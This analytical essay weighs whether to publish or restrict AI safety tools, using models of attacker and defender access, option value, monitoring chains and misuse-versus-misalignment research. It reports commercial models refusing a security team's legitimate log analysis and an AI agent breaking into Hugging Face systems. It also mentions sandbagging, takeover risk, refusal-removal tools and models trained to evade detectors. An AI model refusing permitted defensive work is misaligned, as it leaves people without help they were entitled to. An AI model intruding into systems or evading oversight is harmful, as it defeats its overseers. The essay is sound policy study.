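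Under restriction, each group finds an adequate substitute for the model at a constant average rate, *λ* per year. The chance that a group has found one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*), and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Publication gives the model to everyone at once, so the added benefit to a group at time *t* is the chance that it would still have had no substitute, e^(−*λt*), multiplied by how useful the model is to that group.

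Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The rate for opportunistic attackers is close to zero because they don't go looking. After one year of restriction, the formula gives these results.

| Group | Chance of having found a substitute | What publication would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
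| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Close to 100 percentage points |

In this example, withholding the model delays defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it was meant to stop. Commey proves that this happens whenever sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, provided the model is equally useful to both. If defenders find substitutes faster, withholding the model delays attackers more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 82 percentage points for attackers after a year and 22 for defenders.

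A difference in usefulness can also reverse the result. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at a rate of 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, publication adds 0.68 units of useful capability for attackers and 0.61 for defenders. A steering tool that is excellent at removing refusals but mediocre at finding hidden faults could fit this pattern.

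The bottom row of the table is the best argument for restriction. People who would never steal weights or train a model may still misuse one that is free and easy to install, and withholding it stops nearly all of them until someone else publishes something similar. Commey finds that the case for publication over controlled access always gets stronger when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster. But controlled access remains better, however quickly they find them, if there are enough opportunists or if copies that nobody can recall do enough permanent harm.

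A head start for selected defenders works only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the rate at which they do so and *τ* the length of the head start in years. The chance of success is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *λ* is now the rate for sophisticated attackers. With Commey's figure of 2.5 for *μ*, defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If they need nine months, as the patching figures suggest, the chance drops to about 52%. With slow defenders and very fast attackers (*μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4), it is 11%, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve it. A longer embargo can't make up for defenders who don't use it.

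Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best 32.3% of the time when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, and only 7.7% of the time with a narrower range. The level of opportunistic misuse made a particularly big difference, with controlled access coming out best in 2.5% of the cases where misuse was lowest and 38.2% of those where it was highest.

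The strong results for publishing with safeguards depend partly on the assumption that casual users won't bother to remove them. On that basis, Commey's main example has removable safeguards deterring 62% of opportunistic misuse. The surveys of stripped models call this figure into question, because casual users can just as easily install a copy that someone else has already stripped. For a popular model, the true figure may fall a good deal within weeks of release.

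Commey's rates are also guesses, and the measured lags can't replace them, because a comparable open model appears on the same date for everybody. After that, attackers and defenders differ only in how quickly they can put it to use. The faster such models appear, the less the original developer's restriction affects either side. Cost may then matter more than permission. Moonshot published the weights of its huge Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after launching it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which a state can easily afford but most hospitals can't.

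An incident in the same month shows how restrictions can get in defenders' way. An AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the sensitive records in-house. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The attacker was therefore free of the restrictions that blocked the defenders. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or report how much time it lost.

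The value of restricting a safety tool depends on which of the three groups would use it. Opportunists have little use for an inspection tool that only reports faults, and a capable state can build its own, so withholding it mainly delays universities, journalists and small companies. By contrast, a simple program that removes refusals most helps people who couldn't have removed them themselves, since sophisticated attackers don't need it and testers can manage without it.

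## Why the trade-off resists a solution

A holder deciding whether to publish a safety tool has to compare two expected losses. Let *q* be the chance that the holder abuses the tool over the next ten years, and *H* the loss if it does. Let *r* be the share of that expected loss that release would prevent, either by deterring abuse or by exposing it in time. Let *M* be the added loss from misuse by outsiders. Release is better when

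*q* × *r* × *H* > *M*.

If, for illustration, *q* is 20%, *r* is 30%, *H* is 1,000 units of harm and *M* is 40, release prevents 60 units and adds 40, so the holder should publish. If *q* is 10% instead, release prevents only 30 units and the holder should keep the tool closed. Halving *r* instead has the same effect. The table shows how many units of harm release would prevent at other values of *q* and *r*. Results above 40 favour release.

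| Chance of abuse (*q*) | Release prevents 5% (*r*) | Release prevents 30% (*r*) | Release prevents 60% (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 20% | 10 | **60** | **120** |
| 40% | 20 | **120** | **240** |

A reasonable person could defend any row, because nobody has measured *q*, and the 2026 estimates of a seizure of power are mostly gut judgments about the worst kind of abuse. There is slightly more evidence about *r*. In the AuditBench experiments, the best tool raised an AI investigator's success rate by 22.5 percentage points. Release would prevent 45 units if every extra discovery came in time to stop the abuse, and about 22 if only half did. So even with this fairly good evidence, the result could be above or below 40. For a white-box tool, *r* is close to zero if outsiders can't get the weights.

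*M* also depends on what people compare a release with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If each of 20 releases raises the risk of misuse by 2% over the previous level, the total risk rises by 49%, though each release looks harmless on its own.

### Who owns the option to wait

When the figures are this uncertain, waiting for better ones seems sensible, because publication, unlike secrecy, can't be reversed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing open-weight risks.

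Economists have worked out what it is worth to keep such a choice open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes a planner who can develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent, and the planner will know its true benefits by the second period. If *X* is the net value of developing in the second period, compared with preserving the land, the option value is

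E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. It is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always do at least as well as someone who acts on the average.

Suppose that releasing a safety tool is equally likely to be worth 50 units or −30, and that its holder will learn which in a year. Releasing it now is worth 10 on average. Waiting is worth 25 on average, because the holder can publish in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. The option value of waiting is therefore 15, provided that the delay itself does little harm.

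Fisher points out that waiting is valuable only if the decision maker learns something and is still free to act on it. With a safety tool, the holder is the one who is free to act. An honest holder may well release the tool if it learns that misuse is less likely than it feared. But if release turns out to be worth 50 because the holder is abusing the tool, the holder almost certainly won't release it, since that might expose the abuse. Let *s* be the chance that the holder releases the tool when release turns out to be better. Waiting is then worth 25*s* to the public, and it beats immediate release only if *s* is above 40%.

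Even an honest holder may wait too long. *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information* (Grenadier and Wang, 2005) models companies whose owners leave the timing of an investment to managers with private information. The managers value the option to wait more than the owners do, so they invest later than the owners would like. Owners can at least write a contract that rewards good timing, but the public has no such contract with an AI company.

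*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats an older warning that a delay counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses and a real decision still to make. A company's promise to publish a tool "when it is safe" gives outsiders no rights, and abuse during the wait could do great harm. The paper proposes a small trial as an alternative to committing or waiting. The holder of a safety tool could similarly give it to a few outside auditors, who would learn something about both risks while full release remained possible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also supports gradual adoption when society can learn about the risks of misuse over time, with adoption typically starting slowly and speeding up later. The public would learn much less from the trial if the holder could choose the auditors or stop them from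 publishing.

### Who watches the overseers

Someone else, such as a regulator, could hold the power to order publication. But the regulator might also become corrupt, and so might whoever supervises it. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this endless chain of guards and suggested several ways to end it: honest people with enough power or respect can discourage corruption in others, voters can remove officials who tolerate it, and a few guards can watch one another in a circle.

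Selfish guards can also help. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Higher judicial officials advanced their own careers by setting up a sting operation that led to arrests.

Voters are less useful as guards of a safety tool, because whoever holds the tool could use it to influence what voters read about them. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, sees a similar weakness when guards monitor one another in a circle, since each guard has some indirect control over the person watching them.

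Strulovici studied a chain in which each monitor checks the one before. A company that faces a $10 million fine for abusing a tool would pay an auditor up to that amount to hide the evidence, so the auditor needs a reward of at least $10 million for reporting it. But that reward also tempts the auditor to invent evidence, so a second auditor has to check the first. The fine for a false accusation has to exceed $10 million because the check will sometimes fail. The first auditor would pay the second up to the amount of that fine to avoid exposure, so the second needs an even larger reward.

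Strulovici proves that honest monitoring can't be sustained in such a chain unless the rewards or punishments can grow without limit. A shorter chain doesn't help, because nobody checks the last auditor, who therefore has no reason to do the work properly. The auditor before then has no reason either, and so on back to the first.

The proof assumes that monitors care only about money and that neighbours in the chain can make secret deals. Many real auditors have a conscience, and Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on such people. Strulovici also mentions that several monitors at each level may make collusion harder, which favours having several independent auditors. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that gives a monitor an incentive to do the job even when it takes effort and only the monitor sees the results. But according to Strulovici,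 the contract can fail if the party that hired the monitor makes a deal with the party being watched. For example, a government could hire auditors to watch an AI company and then make a deal with the company to share its power.

*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, also by Strulovici, suggests a better way out. It finds that whether the public can learn the truth from insiders with no ethical motives depends on whether the evidence runs out. A crime leaves limited evidence, but scientists can repeat an experiment to get more. If both the weights and a detector are public, anyone can repeat the test, so nobody has to trust the first person who ran it. But if a company has secretly steered some customers' answers, the evidence may be a few logs that it can delete. Release therefore helps most with abuse that can be tested for repeatedly.

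Developers are also automating oversight internally, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on how to verify AI systems that supervise other AI. An AI overseer is cheap and may be hard to bribe, but whoever trains it can decide what it overlooks.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

The people who know most about *q* work for the holders, and many of those who know most about *M* work for companies that sell closed models. Even their honest mistakes can change the result. If a holder's staff trust their colleagues a little too much and put *q* at 13.3% instead of 20%, release prevents 40 units. If they also worry a little too much about outsiders and put *M* at 50 instead of 40, the answer changes from release to restriction. A company that sells open models has reasons to make the opposite mistakes.

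Academics could be a check on both risks, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) warn in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the AI industry's financial influence on researchers has grown. They want enough well-funded academics to remain independent of the industry.

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models. They recommend stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open models, because the developer can't monitor or recall those models. This recommendation is fairly credible because it goes against Z.AI's interest and could prevent some of its releases. However, the framework leaves out loss-of-control and systemic risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. That may be correct, but leaving them out also serves Z.AI's interests.

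Researchers also tend to specialise in one side of the formula. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a technical answer will require combining AI safety's work on misuse with AI ethics' work on power and access. Until then, the field will have estimates of *M* and worries about *q*, but little work that expresses both in the same units.

### What a clean record can prove

Holders often ask people to judge them by their record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After *n* cases without one, the risk per case could still be as high as 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when *n* is above 30. Suppose ten holders have each had a powerful tool for four years without any known abuse, or 40 years in total. Even if no abuse went undetected, the same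 rule puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/40, or 7.5% per holder per year.

For the ten holders, the limit is 3/40, or 7.5% a year. At that rate, a holder would have about a 54% chance of going wrong within ten years. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 years of good behaviour in total, or 30 from each of the ten holders. The rule also holds only if outsiders notice every abuse. If they notice only a third, the limit rises to about 22% a year.

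Using a best guess doesn't avoid the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when an event has never happened, seemingly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. One common assumption is that every rate of abuse was equally likely before the data were seen. After 40 years without abuse, this gives each holder about a 20% chance of abuse over the next ten. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 10%. With the original figures for *r*, *H* and *M*, two statisticians who had the same data but chose different priors would therefore give opposite advice about release.

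The size of the loss is just as hard to learn from experience. If 99 abuses in 100 each cause a loss of 10 units and the other causes a loss of 100,000, the average is about 1,010, and nearly all of it comes from the one disaster. Someone who had seen only fifty small abuses would estimate *H* at 10 and conclude that release prevents 0.6 units. Misuse can have the same pattern, with many minor crimes and a very small chance of a catastrophe, so a year without serious harm after a release is also weak evidence that the release was safe.

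### Misalignment, misuse and measures that reduce both

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung study a related dilemma, and their answer suggests that the trade-off here is less strict than it looks. They write about AGI, which they define as hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. If its goals differ from its designers' goals, it might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned and does what the people in charge want, those people might use it to take power themselves. They call this misuse whether customers or the designers do it, so their term also covers corruption among those who control the AI.

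They don't think alignment has to lead to misuse. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would not help its users harm any of them. Partial alignment might keep an AI from taking over without making it reliably helpful to people who want to misuse it. An AI that keeps its designers' original goals even after they change their minds would also be harder to use in a long criminal plan, though it might soon become misaligned.

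Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that, in practice, many current alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse, since someone planning a crime needs AI that is predictable and obedient. They looked at only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative. One of their examples is representation engineering, which works much like the steering method in *Science*. Keeping a model's weights closed protects people from malicious customers who might use this technique, but not from malicious designers.

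They are more hopeful about social measures, many of which could reduce both dangers. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, clear liability for harm, checks on customers, and risk assessments by third parties with extensive access. The original figures show how much such measures could matter:

| Situation | Expected loss if the tool stays closed | Expected loss after release |
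|---|---|---|
| *q* is 20% | 200 | 140 + 40 = 180 |
| Audits and liability cut *q* to 10% | 100 | 70 + 40 = 110 |

The measures change the better choice from release to restriction, but the losses under the two choices differ by only 20 units before the measures and 10 after. The measures themselves cut the loss under the better choice from 180 units to 100. Measures that protect the targets of attacks could similarly lower *M*, whoever holds the tool.

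This is a good reason to spend less effort on the argument about release and more on liability and audits. The trade-off would remain, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that publishing powerful weights can reduce one danger while increasing the other. Some of the measures also create new power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists concentration of power and threats to privacy among the risks of controlling AI through its computer chips. For example, requiring chip owners to check their customers gives someone a list of who is training what. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls periodically and adding procedural safeguards. They also discuss requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can start. A company could adopt the same rule for steering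 a public model, so that no change took effect without an outsider's approval.

### Tools that detect and tools that modify

The decision is much easier for a tool that only detects deception. Attackers have little use for such a tool, so *M* might be 2 instead of 40. If releasing it prevents 20% of the expected loss from abuse, release is better whenever *q* is above 1%. Releasing a tool that only removes refusals might prevent 5% of that loss and add 40 units of misuse, so *q* would have to be above 80% for release to be better. People who disagree widely about *q* could still agree to publish the detector and withhold the other tool. These figures are also invented, and they assume that outsiders can run the detector on the model in question and that developers don't train their models to evade it.

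Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what AI does. They consider robustness research promising because it aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. They also want safety tests to consider misuse by designers and people who steal the weights, as well as ordinary users.

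Detection can't be separated from modification in methods like the one in *Science*, which uses the same pattern for both. Keeping the pattern private wouldn't help if the weights were public, because outsiders could quickly find it themselves. Some detection also depends on modification, as in the sandbagging experiments, where auditors did slightly better once they could retrain the models.
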